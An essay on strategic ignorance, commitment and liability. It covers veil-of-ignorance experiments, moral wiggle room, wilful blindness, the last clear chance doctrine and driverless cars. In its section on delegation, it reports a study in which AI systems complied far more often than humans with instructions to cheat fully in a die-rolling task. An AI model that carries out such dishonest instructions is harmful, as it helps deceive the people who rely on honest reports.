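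Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2025), in *On the performance of rule-based contribution schemes under endowment heterogeneity*, found that unequal starting wealth limited how much groups of four gained from a rule for contributing to something that benefited them all. This fits the idea that known differences hinder cooperation, but the result concerns how unequal people are, so it provides little evidence on whether they should agree on a rule before learning their positions. The case for agreeing first, which is the claim that matters most for bargaining, therefore has the least experimental support.

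### Whether people keep the agreement

Once a principle was in place, students in 28 of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments earned money by correcting spelling mistakes in the works of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Eighteen groups chose their own principle, and the experimenters imposed a guaranteed minimum on the other ten. After each of three rounds, the experimenters taxed the better earners to bring the others up to the minimum.

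The students' preferences barely changed after they experienced the tax. Of 105 students, 68 ranked the guaranteed minimum first before the work began and 66 did so at the end. Among students who received transfers, those in groups that had chosen their principle increased their corrections from 3.7 in the first round to 5.4 in the last, while those with an imposed principle stayed at about 3.

Because the experimenters deducted the tax, students who resented it could not refuse to pay. The results show that students still approved of the rule, which is easier than paying voluntarily. Both kinds of group were also equally ignorant of their future earnings, so the comparison concerns whether people had a say in the rule.

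Weidinger and colleagues used a stricter test of approval. They moved participants to a new position after the game and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst-placed and now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position stuck with their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it.

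Part of that gap probably reflects who made the choice. The informed participants in this comparison were all badly placed when they chose, so many of them presumably wanted help for themselves and dropped the principle once it stopped helping them. The uninformed participants had no such motive. The two smallest variations, with known bots and with neutral labels, showed no clear difference in how often people stuck with a costly choice.

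*Give Everybody a Voice!* (Engel and Rockenbach, 2014) tested a nonbinding vote on contributions to a common fund. Each group of seven had four active players, who could each contribute 0, 10 or 20 tokens per round, and three bystanders, who could do nothing. Each token contributed gave every active player 0.4. In some groups it also gave each bystander 0.2, and in others it took 0.2 from each. After ten rounds, all seven voted on how much the active players should contribute in the next ten, and then a random draw assigned new roles.

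| Effect of contributions on bystanders | Groups that voted for 20 | Change in average contribution after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 of 9 | −2.7 |
| None | 6 of 9 | +3.1 |
| Benefit | 6 of 9 | +0.5, too small to distinguish from chance |

When bystanders stood to be harmed, the active players limited their contributions in line with the vote, although contributing more would have benefited them as a group. Contributions rose when bystanders were unaffected, and a comparison with groups that restarted without voting suggests that the vote itself raised contributions by about 2.5 tokens.

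When contributions benefited bystanders, groups voted for high contributions but then mostly ignored the result. If three active players contribute 20 each and the fourth contributes nothing, the contributors end the round with 24 each, the fourth player with 44, and each bystander with 32. Active players gave less after rounds in which bystanders had out-earned them. Each token added 1.2 to the group's total payoff in this condition, twice as much as when bystanders were unaffected, so groups broke the agreement where keeping it would have raised the total payoff most.

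The votes were not fully impartial. Where contributions did harm, people who had been bystanders in the first ten rounds were much more likely to vote for zero contributions, although their old role did not predict their new one. Every vote took place before people learned their new roles, so the experiment measures the effect of voting but does not compare these votes with votes by people who already knew their roles.

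Other experiments suggest that compliance depends on whether people made the agreement together. Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi (2015), in *The social contract in the laboratory*, found that people were likely to follow an unenforced rule for dividing money, even against their own interest, if they had agreed on it together behind a veil of ignorance. *Conformity preferences and the Rawlsian sense of justice* (2025) describes a related experiment in which the people who followed the agreed rule were those who expected others to follow it. This expectation may have led them to comply, but people who intend to keep an agreement may also just assume that others will.

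People sometimes keep agreements made behind a veil even when nothing enforces them, at least when the sums are small and nobody feels exploited. These experiments don't show that the veil is the reason, since people may feel just as bound by an agreement they made knowing their positions.

### Constitutions and treaties

Evidence from real negotiations is even thinner. Gerber and colleagues cite Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), who argued that the veil plays no role in practice, drawing on Charles Beard's 1913 work on the American constitution, which emphasised the framers' economic interests. That conclusion seems too strong, because a delegate can have obvious interests and still not know how a particular clause will affect those interests in thirty years.

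Engel and Rockenbach give contrary examples. Before anyone knows which town will suffer an environmental accident, a legislature may make the affected town responsible for the cleanup. Members of the World Trade Organization can adopt general rules without knowing which future disputes those rules will decide. These cases show that people make rules under uncertainty, but not that the same people would have failed to agree if they had known more.

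Uncertainty is not randomly assigned in real negotiations, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Governments that negotiate early, before they know who will gain, also negotiate before industries have invested heavily and organised to protect themselves. Early treaties may be vaguer and less demanding, which makes them easier to sign and keep. As time passes, governments learn both how serious a problem is and who will bear the cost, and in the treaty models those two kinds of learning can have opposite effects. Researchers also can't observe what delegates privately expected, and a delegate who expects to gain has good reason to claim not to know.

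A convincing study would need something like a forecast of each country's gains, published on a date unrelated to the talks, so that some negotiators saw it before they signed and others afterwards. But governments usually commission such forecasts because they are about to negotiate.

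## Experiments on ignorance as an excuse and as a sign of trustworthiness

Schelling's motorist avoids the police officer's eye because a driver who hasn't seen an order can't openly defy it. The officer may prefer not to see the driver either. Schelling pointed out that an officer who notices deliberate disobedience has to leave the traffic and write a ticket, or the police will lose their reputation for enforcing orders. He thought adults do something similar when they don't ask for permission they expect to be refused. Going ahead after a refusal is more serious than going ahead without asking, and the person who refused would have to respond.

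In these cases, ignorance is useful because someone else would react to what a person knows. But people also avoid information when the person affected can't react.

### Not looking at what a choice does to someone else

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a *dictator game*, in which one person divides money and the recipient has no say. In the basic version, the dictator could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or choose $5 for each. Fourteen of 19 dictators (74%) chose the equal split.

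In another version, dictators could see their own payoffs but not the recipient's, which depended on which of two equally likely states applied:

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| **$6 option** | dictator 6, recipient 1 | dictator 6, recipient 5 |
| **$5 option** | dictator 5, recipient 5 | dictator 5, recipient 1 |

Dictators could click a button to find out for free whether their interests conflicted with the recipient's, and 14 of 32 chose not to. When interests conflicted, only 6 of 16 dictators chose the equal split.

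Someone who wants to be fair needs to click, because the $5 option is fair in one state and leaves both people worse off in the other. But a dictator who hasn't clicked has no unselfish reason to give up the extra dollar, because each option gives the recipient $3 on average.

Dana and colleagues also tested a version that offered an excuse other than ignorance. As Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes it, two dictators chose together, and the selfish outcome occurred only if both wanted it. Each was much more likely to make the selfish choice than a dictator who chose alone. This suggests that many people want to avoid responsibility, and that ignorance is only one way to do so.

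These groups were small, but many researchers have since repeated the hidden-information experiment. Vu and colleagues combined the results in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40% avoided information they could easily have had. When people could avoid the information, they were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous than when the experimenters told them the consequences. That is less than half the drop of about 36 points in the original experiment.

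People who chose to learn the consequences were 7 points more likely to be generous than people who received the information automatically, according to Medical Xpress (2023). So generous people tend to look, but this sorting can't explain the overall drop, because the average would stay the same if everyone behaved the same way whether or not they could avoid the information. If having a choice didn't affect the people who looked, about 39% of those who looked away (15.6 divided by 40) would have been generous had someone told them the facts, and the rest would have been selfish anyway.

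This result differs from that of Offer and colleagues' experiment on unfair offers, where the chance to remain ignorant did not clearly change how many offers people rejected. Those people could avoid learning of a reason to punish someone else, whereas dictators avoid learning of a reason to give up their own money.

### Why people look away

Vu and colleagues think many people avoid learning how their choices affect others in order to protect their self-image. If dictators knowingly take $6 and leave someone $1, they learn something unpleasant about themselves. If they take $6 without finding out what the other person gets, they can still believe that they would have been fair had they known. This is similar to the motorist's trick, except that dictators make the excuse to themselves.

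An alternative explanation is that people care what others will think. *Face saving or fair minded* (2013) discusses evidence that people may share money in dictator games partly because they don't want even an anonymous recipient to think badly of them. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested part of this explanation with a double-blind design, in which the experimenters couldn't connect a choice with the person who made it. Many people still chose ignorance and were less fair, so a wish to impress the experimenters can't be the whole explanation.

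*Inconvenient Truths* (2014) reports that more people stayed ignorant when the fair option would cost them more, but the size of the possible benefit to the other person had little effect. If people stayed ignorant mainly to avoid feeling guilty about the harm, the size of the harm should have mattered more. The pattern fits people who already know what they want to do and are avoiding a reason not to do it.

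The order in which people see the payoffs may encourage this. In the original design, dictators see their own payoffs first and may focus on the extra dollar before thinking about anyone else. Moradi and Nesterov (2017), in *First Show Me the Money*, varied which payoffs were hidden and when dictators could reveal them. Some people may also simply not click the button, as many seem to have done in Offer and colleagues' pilot study when "Proceed" was already selected. If experimenters count everyone who doesn't click as avoiding the truth, they will therefore include some people who were only in a hurry.

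### Leaving the dishonest part to a machine

People can also avoid responsibility by leaving the details to someone else. The economist Konow gives the example of companies that pay consultants to recommend or carry out dismissals that the companies could handle themselves.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a die-rolling task in which reporting a higher number earned more money. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give a machine an explicit rule for what to report after each roll, about 75% were honest. When they only had to choose a goal for the machine, on a scale from maximising accuracy to maximising profit, 12% to 16% chose complete honesty.

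Participants who move a dial towards profit can leave the lie unstated, instead of plainly ordering it with a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Their excuse resembles the dictator's, but they are much less ignorant. Dictators who don't click really don't know whether they are hurting anyone, whereas participants with a dial can easily see that a machine can earn more from a fixed set of die rolls only by misreporting them. They avoided giving an explicit order to lie more than they avoided knowing what the machine would do.

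A human subordinate might refuse to cheat when asked. Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language and found that AI systems were far more likely than human agents to comply when the instructions asked them to cheat fully.

### Wilful blindness

If the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing, people can escape punishment by choosing not to know. Courts in many countries therefore treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge, under a doctrine called *wilful blindness*.

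The US Supreme Court set out a test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, using one bought in Hong Kong that carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He found no infringement, and Pentalpha supplied the fryers to American sellers. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts are patent infringement.

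Under the Court's test, a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning it. The Court decided that a jury could reasonably find that Pentalpha, which had kept from its lawyer the detail most likely to lead him to the patent, met both conditions.

A lot of convenient ignorance doesn't meet the test. A lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha deliberately ignored a known risk, but the Supreme Court rejected that standard as too weak. Recklessness (knowing of a substantial risk and going ahead anyway) and negligence (not knowing of a risk one should have known about) aren't enough either. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected to the doctrine itself. He argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges shouldn't extend a statute by treating it as if it were.

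Most of Dana's dictators would probably pass this test easily. They thought there was only a 50% chance that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, and they only left a button unpressed. The test also requires evidence of what somebody suspected. A manager who has arranged in advance for bad news to stay with subordinates may never suspect anything specific enough to count. Konow mentions that the heads of Enron and WorldCom claimed ignorance when their companies got into trouble, and that lenders chose not to document applicants' incomes before the financial crisis of 2007–08.

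A legislature can remove the excuse more simply by making people liable whether or not they knew, as it does for many traffic offences, but this also punishes those whose ignorance was innocent. Anyone judging an excuse faces a similar choice. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models observers who decide whether to trust a person based on past behaviour, when that person may have had a good excuse for not contributing to a shared project. In this model, contributing earns trust because it requires a sacrifice, even if it benefits nobody. Observers who are unsure of a person's loyalty may therefore demand a visible sacrifice even if that person claims a legitimate excuse.

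### Helping without checking the cost

Dictators who look away avoid learning how their choice will affect someone else. Others might think better of them if they instead avoided learning what they themselves stood to lose. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) give the example of a colleague who agrees to proofread a paper without asking how long it is, and who seems more dependable than one who asks first. They explain this with a model they call the *envelope game*.

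In each round, a helper receives a sealed envelope that states how much the helper would get by defecting against a partner. The helper decides whether to open it, and then whether to cooperate or defect. The partner sees both decisions and ends or continues the relationship. If the partner continues, there is another round with probability w.

Suppose that w is 0.8 and that the helper gets 1 from each round of cooperation. Lasting cooperation is then worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 on average, including the current round. Defecting brings 2 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1. The partner gains 1 when the helper cooperates and loses 10 when the helper defects. The average payoffs are as follows, with the helper's first:

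| Helper's strategy | Partner ends if the helper looks | Partner ends if the helper defects | Partner always ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate without looking** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **Look, but always cooperate** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **Look, and defect only at 12** | 2.1, −0.1 | 7.5, −0.4 | 2.1, −0.1 |
| **Always defect** | 3, −10 | 3, −10 | 3, −10 |

A helper who looks and finds a 12 will defect, because 12 is more than the 5 from cooperating. If the partner tolerated looking, the helper would look every time, defect at 12 and average 7.5, while the partner would lose by staying. If the partner leaves as soon as the helper looks, the helper's best alternative to cooperating without looking is to defect immediately, for an average of 2 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.1 = 3. The helper does better to leave the envelope sealed and cooperate for 5.

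Write a for the helper's payoff from a round of cooperation, c₁ and c₂ for the small and large temptations, and p for the probability of the small one. Hoffman and colleagues show that not looking makes cooperation possible where looking would destroy it if

p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₂ ≤ a/(1 − w) < c₂.

In the example, this is 3 ≤ 5 < 12. If lasting cooperation were worth 15, the helper would cooperate even after finding a 12, so the partner would have no reason to care whether the helper looked. If it were worth only 2.5, the helper would defect without looking.

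The model also requires that defection be harmful enough. In this example, a helper who defects only at 12 gives the partner an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 per round. If each defection cut the partner's payoff by 5 instead of 10, the average would be 0.4, and the partner would do better to accept a helper who looked.

If the helper never looks, the partner loses nothing by no longer checking, which seems to undermine the threat to leave. The partner is a little like Bagwell's follower, who ignores a signal because the leader's choice already seems certain. Hoffman and colleagues answer that even a small chance that the helper will look gives the partner a reason to pay attention, and they show that cooperation without looking can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It also often emerged when they simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread. But the helper defecting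 and the partner leaving is also always an equilibrium, and some simulated populations ended up there.

The partner has to be able to see whether the helper looked. If the helper could open the envelope secretly, they would do so and defect at 12. A partner who foresaw this would leave after the first round whatever happened, so the helper would defect at once and get 3 instead of 5. Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can look while appearing not to, which they think is realistic in some situations because people who consider what they would give up by helping ask questions, take longer to answer and sometimes blush.

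Their model also explains why the same observer might admire one kind of ignorance and condemn another. Voters may want a politician to find out how many people a war would kill, but not how it would affect the next election. Estimating the deaths helps protect other people, while a politician's support for the war becomes less dependable if it depends on the expected harm to their chances of re-election.

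### Whether people trust those who don't look

Hoffman told the Harvard Gazette (2015) that in real life people continue relationships only with those who don't open the envelope. This claim is stronger than his own model supports. In the model, nobody should mind a business partner who checks the figures if the temptations are small or the possible harm is slight. The paper offers possible explanations for romantic love, taboos and friends who don't keep track of favours, but doesn't test them.

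Hoffman and colleagues cite a suggestive experiment in which people read about someone returning a lost wallet and judged them more favourably if they hadn't hesitated. They also cite findings that people cooperate more when they decide quickly, and suggest that quick decisions may show that someone isn't weighing what they could lose. The evidence on quick decisions has since weakened. A *Registered Replication Report* on a well-known experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) produced results consistent with time pressure having no effect on cooperation. Among people who met the time limits, cooperation did differ by about 10 percentage points between conditions, but leaving out everyone who missed the limits can create a difference by itself.

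Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, ran two more direct tests. In the first, participants could find out the exact cost of helping someone before deciding whether to help. The second measured how long they spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision. Observers also trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

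If that is right, people know that others will trust them less if they look, and they avoid looking when someone is watching. It would also mean that saving effort is not their only reason for skipping the calculation, which takes the same effort whether or not anyone can see it.

However, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, failed to replicate the result they selected from this paper. They used 1,826 participants, compared with the original 735, and chose their sample sizes to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. They tested one central result from each of 26 papers and replicated 14. They warn that a failed replication doesn't necessarily discredit a paper's other results, so either the effect of being observed or the extra trust could still be real.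 The replication database FORRT records no other attempt. For now, the model gives better reason to expect such effects than the experiments do.

People may also avoid learning what generosity would cost them so that they aren't tempted to be selfish. *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* (Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues, 2019) describes a dictator game by Kandul and Ritov in which dictators knew the recipient's payoff but could avoid learning their own. A considerable number avoided it for this reason, which is the reverse of what Dana's dictators did.

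Bruttel and colleagues themselves studied ignorance of when a relationship will end. Pairs of players chose repeatedly between cooperating and defecting. A player always earned more in the current round by defecting, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. The game lasted 7 to 17 rounds, and each of the 384 participants could ask beforehand for the exact number.

Players who know which round is the last have a reason to defect in it, since nobody can retaliate afterward. Refusing to find out could therefore show a partner that a player isn't planning a last-round defection. But the sign is ambiguous, because a player who intends to defect from the start has no use for the information either.

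Pairs in which neither player knew the game's length cooperated more in the first and last rounds. But they earned no more overall, because their cooperation fell faster in the middle of the game. After the seventh round, any round might be the last, and players may have defected for fear that their partner would do so first. The decline was steepest when players didn't know that their partner had also chosen not to know the length.

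## Law and road behaviour when one party has the last chance to avoid a collision

In 1842 the English Court of Exchequer decided a case about a donkey run over by a wagon. The donkey's owner had tied its forefeet together and left it to graze at the side of a road about eight yards wide. The wagon and its three horses came down a slight slope at a "smartish pace", with the driver some way behind the horses. Whitney's *Davies v. Mann* reproduces an abridged report of the case.

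The wagon's owner argued that when both sides are at fault, neither can sue. He relied on *Butterfield v. Forrester*, in which a man who rode into an obstruction on the highway got nothing, because he would have seen it if he had been riding with ordinary care. The judges in the donkey case replied that a claimant's negligence defeats the claim only if the claimant could still have avoided the consequences of the defendant's negligence. Without that limit, one judge remarked, a man might justify driving over somebody asleep in the road. The rider in *Butterfield* could have avoided the obstruction, whereas the donkey could not get out of the wagon's way and the driver could have slowed down. The court therefore let the jury's award of 40 shillings stand.

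The doctrine of *last clear chance* grew from this. It lets a careless claimant recover full damages from a defendant who negligently missed the last chance to prevent the harm. The doctrine softened the rule that a claimant who was even slightly negligent got nothing.

Courts once applied similar reasoning to harm done to third parties. Abraham and White (2025), in *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse*, trace a "last wrongdoer" rule to an English case of 1806. Only the last person to do wrong was liable, apparently because holding one party responsible was simpler and more certain. Courts later abandoned the rule, so someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend is now liable to the people the friend injures. The last clear chance doctrine likewise put the whole loss on one party, but it applied when the earlier wrongdoer was also the victim.

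### Helpless and inattentive claimants

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, distinguishes careless claimants who are helpless from those who are merely inattentive. Someone whose foot is stuck in a railway track is helpless, and can recover damages if the train driver saw the danger or would have seen it by keeping a proper lookout. Someone strolling along the track reading a newspaper is inattentive, and can recover only if the driver saw them and had reason to realise that they weren't paying attention. The stroller could still have stepped aside at the last moment, so the driver's chance to prevent the accident came no later than the stroller's.

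This distinction, though reasonable, gives drivers a reason not to notice. Suppose the driver can prevent an accident costing 100 by braking, at a cost of 20. A driver who sees the stroller must either spend the 20 or pay the 100, while one who is looking elsewhere owes the stroller nothing. The court reacts to what the driver knew, much as Schelling's police officer reacts to a motorist who has seen the signal. The driver is therefore better off not knowing, and the accident causes a loss of 100 that braking would have prevented for 20.

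Drivers also watch the road for their own safety, so the effect is probably small between two cars. It could matter more for a train driver, who is in little danger from a person on foot. The rule for helpless claimants avoids the problem because the test is what a careful driver would have seen. This also means the court does not have to decide whether a driver who says "I never saw him" is telling the truth.

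A defendant might instead escape liability by being unable to stop. In *British Columbia Electric Railway v. Loach* (1916), a tram with a defective brake hit a cart whose occupants had gone onto a level crossing without looking. With a good brake, the tram driver could have stopped after seeing the cart. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Canada, held that the company couldn't rely on having destroyed its own last chance to stop. Many American courts didn't extend liability that far, and the *Restatement*'s test is only whether the defendant failed to use an opportunity that still existed. Under that test, a company that sends out a tram with bad brakes may be better protected against a careless claimant than one whose driver forgets to use good brakes.

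### Giving the last chance away on purpose

Schelling describes commitment in bargaining as a way to leave the last clear chance with the other party, who must fully understand the situation. His simplest example is a driver who speeds up until stopping is impossible. The other driver, on realising this, has to yield.

Suppose Row, travelling at 30 metres per second, and Column, travelling at 20, will reach a crossing at the same time, and each car can slow by 7 metres per second every second. Row's last chance to stop short of the crossing comes 2.1 seconds before the collision, and Column's comes 1.4 seconds before it. For the 0.7 seconds in between, only Column can prevent the crash. Many drivers need longer than that to notice a danger and brake, so Column has to predict that Row won't stop, and has to start braking while Row still could. If Column has also accelerated to 30, both drivers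 lose their last chance to stop at the same moment, and neither gains an advantage.

If courts always made the last driver able to brake pay for the crash, this tactic would be stronger, because Row would expect compensation if it failed. Schelling similarly imagines that the first driver to become fully and visibly insured wins the right of way, since that driver has no reason left to avoid an accident. In the earlier game of Chicken, insurance has this effect if it makes a crash better for Row than swerving while Column goes straight.

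An insurer could sell Row the policy cheaply, because Column would always swerve. Column couldn't then buy the same policy, because no company would insure a driver who was bound to crash into Row. Real insurers don't cover everything a driver loses in a crash, and they usually refuse to pay for deliberate crashes. Schelling's more serious example is a strike fund shared by several unions, which visibly reduces each union's reason to avoid a strike. He also observes that other motorists keep clear of taxi drivers, who he says don't care about dents.

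The last chance to avoid a collision can pass between the parties several times. In May 1957, according to a newspaper report that Schelling cites, striking railway workers in Japan sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and stopped 48 passenger trains and 144 freight trains. The strikers could stay on the tracks because the engineers were able to stop the trains. Schelling suggests that an engineer should set the train to creep forward, climb down where the strikers can see him, walk through the station and jump back on when the train catches up. While he is off the train, only the strikers can prevent the accident.

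The engineer is at a disadvantage while he is in the cab because he can stop the train faster than a packed crowd can clear the track. The strikers could restore that disadvantage by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but they would have to tell him before he got off. If he has already climbed down, nobody can prevent the accident.

Schelling takes another example from a comic strip. A pilot wants to protect a ship from capture, but he has no authority to attack the pursuing vessels, and their crews wouldn't believe a threat. He has his planes drop burning fuel in a ring around the vessels, which leaves the crews to decide whether to reverse their engines or sail into the flames.

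Gradual pressure can have the same effect. Schelling says a landlord can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to throw them out. The landlord has already acted, and the tenants must decide each day how much discomfort to put up with. If things go badly, outsiders may blame the tenants for being stubborn. The law can assign blame differently, and in many places shutting off the utilities is an illegal eviction.

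### Who should pay to prevent the accident

Suppose hitting the donkey would cost 100. The owner could prevent the accident for 5 by renting a field, and the driver could prevent it for 20 by slowing down. If the duty to avoid the collision always falls on the driver, he will spend 20 to avoid paying 100. The owner foresees this and doesn't rent the field. Preventing the accident then costs 20 instead of 5.

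A court could instead reject the owner's claim. The driver would then have no legal reason to slow down, and the owner would rent the field to avoid losing the donkey. This fits the main result of Shavell's *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially* (1982, published in a journal in 1983), which is that liability rules lead to the best behaviour if they make the later party act optimally when, and only when, the earlier party has done so. The prospect of a driver who won't slow down for a badly kept donkey is a kind of threat to its owner, and the driver doesn't have to carry it out if it works.

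Shavell also found that the result may fail in an extension of his model. A faulty gate can be enough to make this kind of threat expensive. Suppose one donkey in ten escapes from its field onto the road, and the court can't tell an escaped donkey from one whose owner never rented a field. If the owner has no claim, the driver won't spend 20 to save an escaped donkey worth 100.

Wittman (1981), in *Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs*, approaches last clear chance as a problem of pricing, alongside related rules such as an injured person's duty to limit the damage. In this example, a price of 20 works. An owner whose donkey is on the road pays the 20 that it costs the driver to slow down. If the driver hits the donkey anyway, the owner bears 20 of the loss and the driver pays the other 80:

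| Rule | What the owner does | What the driver does if the donkey is on the road | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver always bears the duty | Leaves the donkey on the road | Slows down | 20 |
| Owner has no claim | Rents the field | Doesn't slow down | 15 |
| Owner pays 20, driver pays the rest | Rents the field | Slows down | 7 |

The court can set this price without knowing what a field costs. If a field cost 30, the owner would leave the donkey on the road and pay the driver 20, which would be the cheapest solution.

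A driver who slows down in time usually has nothing to sue for, because negligence law compensates people for harm and slowing down prevented any. A fine can partly fill this gap, because the owner has to pay it whether or not anybody hits the donkey. In this example, a fine of 25 would make the field worth renting even if the police noticed only one stray donkey in four. The driver could still have a duty to slow down.

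### Why courts stopped using the doctrine

Under *comparative negligence*, a court divides the loss according to each side's share of the fault. Britain adopted it by statute in 1945, and most American states did so in the second half of the twentieth century. Once a careless claimant could recover part of the loss instead of nothing, courts had much less need for last clear chance, which shifted all of the loss to the defendant. California's Supreme Court abolished last clear chance as a separate rule when it adopted comparative negligence in 1975. The doctrine survives in the few states that still bar careless claimants, such as Maryland and Virginia.

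Dividing the loss is fairer, but it doesn't necessarily solve the incentive problem. If the court would split the 100 equally, the driver would still rather spend 20 on slowing down than pay 50, so he slows down. There is then no loss to divide, and the owner still saves the 5 by not renting the field. Comparative negligence changes the owner's behaviour only if some drivers are careless. If one driver in five fails to slow down, an owner who bears half the loss expects to lose 10 by leaving the donkey on the road, and so rents the field. Under last clear chance, the owner would recover the full 100 from the careless driver and so wouldn't rent it.

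The all-or-nothing approach also survives in a rule called *avoidable consequences*. If a patient injured by someone's negligence carelessly ignores a doctor's advice and gets worse, the patient gets no compensation for the harm they could have avoided. The American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatements*, had adopted a comparative approach to such cases in the 1990s. According to Abraham and White, the reporters on a later project proposed to keep the older rule, seemingly unaware of the conflict. In 2022 a motion to follow the comparative approach lost by 33 votes to 36. Abraham and White found no persuasive reason for treating kinds of sequential wrongdoing so differently. They blame a system in which lawyers argue to win particular appeals and have little reason to make separate doctrines consistent.

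### The rule at sea

Under the international collision regulations of 1972, when two power-driven ships are crossing, the one that has the other on its right must keep out of the way. Rule 17 requires the other, the *stand-on vessel*, to keep its course and speed. Limiting its freedom to manoeuvre helps both ships, because the crew giving way can predict where it will be and the ships are less likely to turn into each other.

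The master of a stand-on vessel can't simply hold course until the ships collide. Rule 17 allows the master to manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't taking appropriate action. Once the ships are so close that the other ship can't avoid a collision alone, the master must do whatever will best help to avoid it. The previous regulations imposed this duty but didn't give the earlier permission, so the master of a large ship had to wait until it might be too late to turn.

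The final duty removes the advantage of insisting on the right of way, but it could give an advantage to a master who ought to give way and carries on, confident that the other ship will eventually turn. Under Rule 17, his duty to give way therefore continues throughout. Courts in most seafaring countries also divide the cost of a collision in proportion to fault, so his ship's owner would probably pay for much of it. If the other ship turns in time, though, its owner pays for the detour, just as the wagon driver is the one who has to slow down.

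Another rule requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times. A master therefore can't escape blame by not having seen the other ship, unlike the train driver who didn't see the inattentive stroller.

### Cars that always stop

A driverless car that reliably brakes for pedestrians will take the last clear chance to avoid a collision whenever it can. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball (2018) modelled crossing the street as a version of Chicken and concluded that pedestrians would be able to behave with impunity because the cars would avoid risk. This might make city neighbourhoods better for walking, but it would slow the cars and could put people off using them.

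In the model, a pedestrian's decision to cross depends on how likely an approaching car is to fail to stop. Suppose the pedestrian gains 1 from crossing immediately and loses 10,000 from being hit. The pedestrian then steps out only if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 10,000. The pedestrian waits if one human driver in 1,000 fails to stop, but crosses if only one driverless car in 100,000 does. Human drivers therefore keep their right of way partly because some of them are distracted, for example by their phones.

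If pedestrians couldn't tell driverless cars from human-driven ones, they would keep waiting until about 91% of cars were driverless. An operator therefore has a reason to make its cars look ordinary. In 2016 a Volvo engineer told *The Observer* that the company would leave the self-driving cars in a planned London trial unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't bully them. Leaving a car unmarked doesn't protect it if it has conspicuous sensors on the roof.

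Braking distance also limits a pedestrian's impunity. In January 2026, a Waymo driverless taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. At 17 miles per hour, even a car that reacts instantly needs roughly four metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out closer than that, nobody has a last clear chance to avoid the collision.

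### How people treat them

An early field experiment found little sign that pedestrians exploited a car that seemed to have no driver. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) hid the driver in a costume that looked like a car seat and observed 67 people who encountered the car. Pedestrians generally dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. But the encounters were brief, and the car was new to them. People in the Copenhagen bargaining experiment needed several rounds to learn what their partners would do, and residents of a city with robotaxis get far more practice than the pedestrians in *Ghost Driver* did.

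Some people have learned to exploit the caution of driverless cars. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise driverless taxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. In 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo taxi there and harassed the woman inside, who couldn't leave because the car wouldn't drive at them. A human driver might have reversed or edged forward until they moved. We can't tell from these incidents how often people exploit this caution, because nobody films the many pedestrians who wait for the light.

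Some of the cars' difficulties also have causes other than exploitation. *The Halting Problem* (Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) studied videos of Waymo and Tesla systems in traffic and found that the cars sometimes failed to yield, and sometimes failed to go when another road user yielded to them. The second failure delays the car even when other road users are polite.

### Making the cars pushier

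*The New York Times* reported in 2015 that one of Google's self-driving test cars had got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. In late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo's taxis had begun to drive much more like impatient humans, for example by pulling away the instant a light turned green. Waymo said it aimed to make the cars "confidently assertive".

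Starting promptly can settle who goes first at a four-way stop or when two lanes merge. Either car could sensibly go first, and the other driver also wants to avoid a crash and can still brake. The other driver only needs to expect the first car to go, so the first driver doesn't have to be committed to crashing.

Assertive driving works less well against a pedestrian who has already stepped out. The car will brake, so anyone who knows that can ignore it when it edges forward, and no responsible operator could make the threat real. Waymo also has less room to be assertive than a single impatient driver, because a software change affects its whole fleet. It recalled its software in December 2025 after its taxis had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and American safety investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026. The fault may have been unrelated to the new driving style, but regulators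 are unlikely to be more forgiving of a risk that a company took deliberately.

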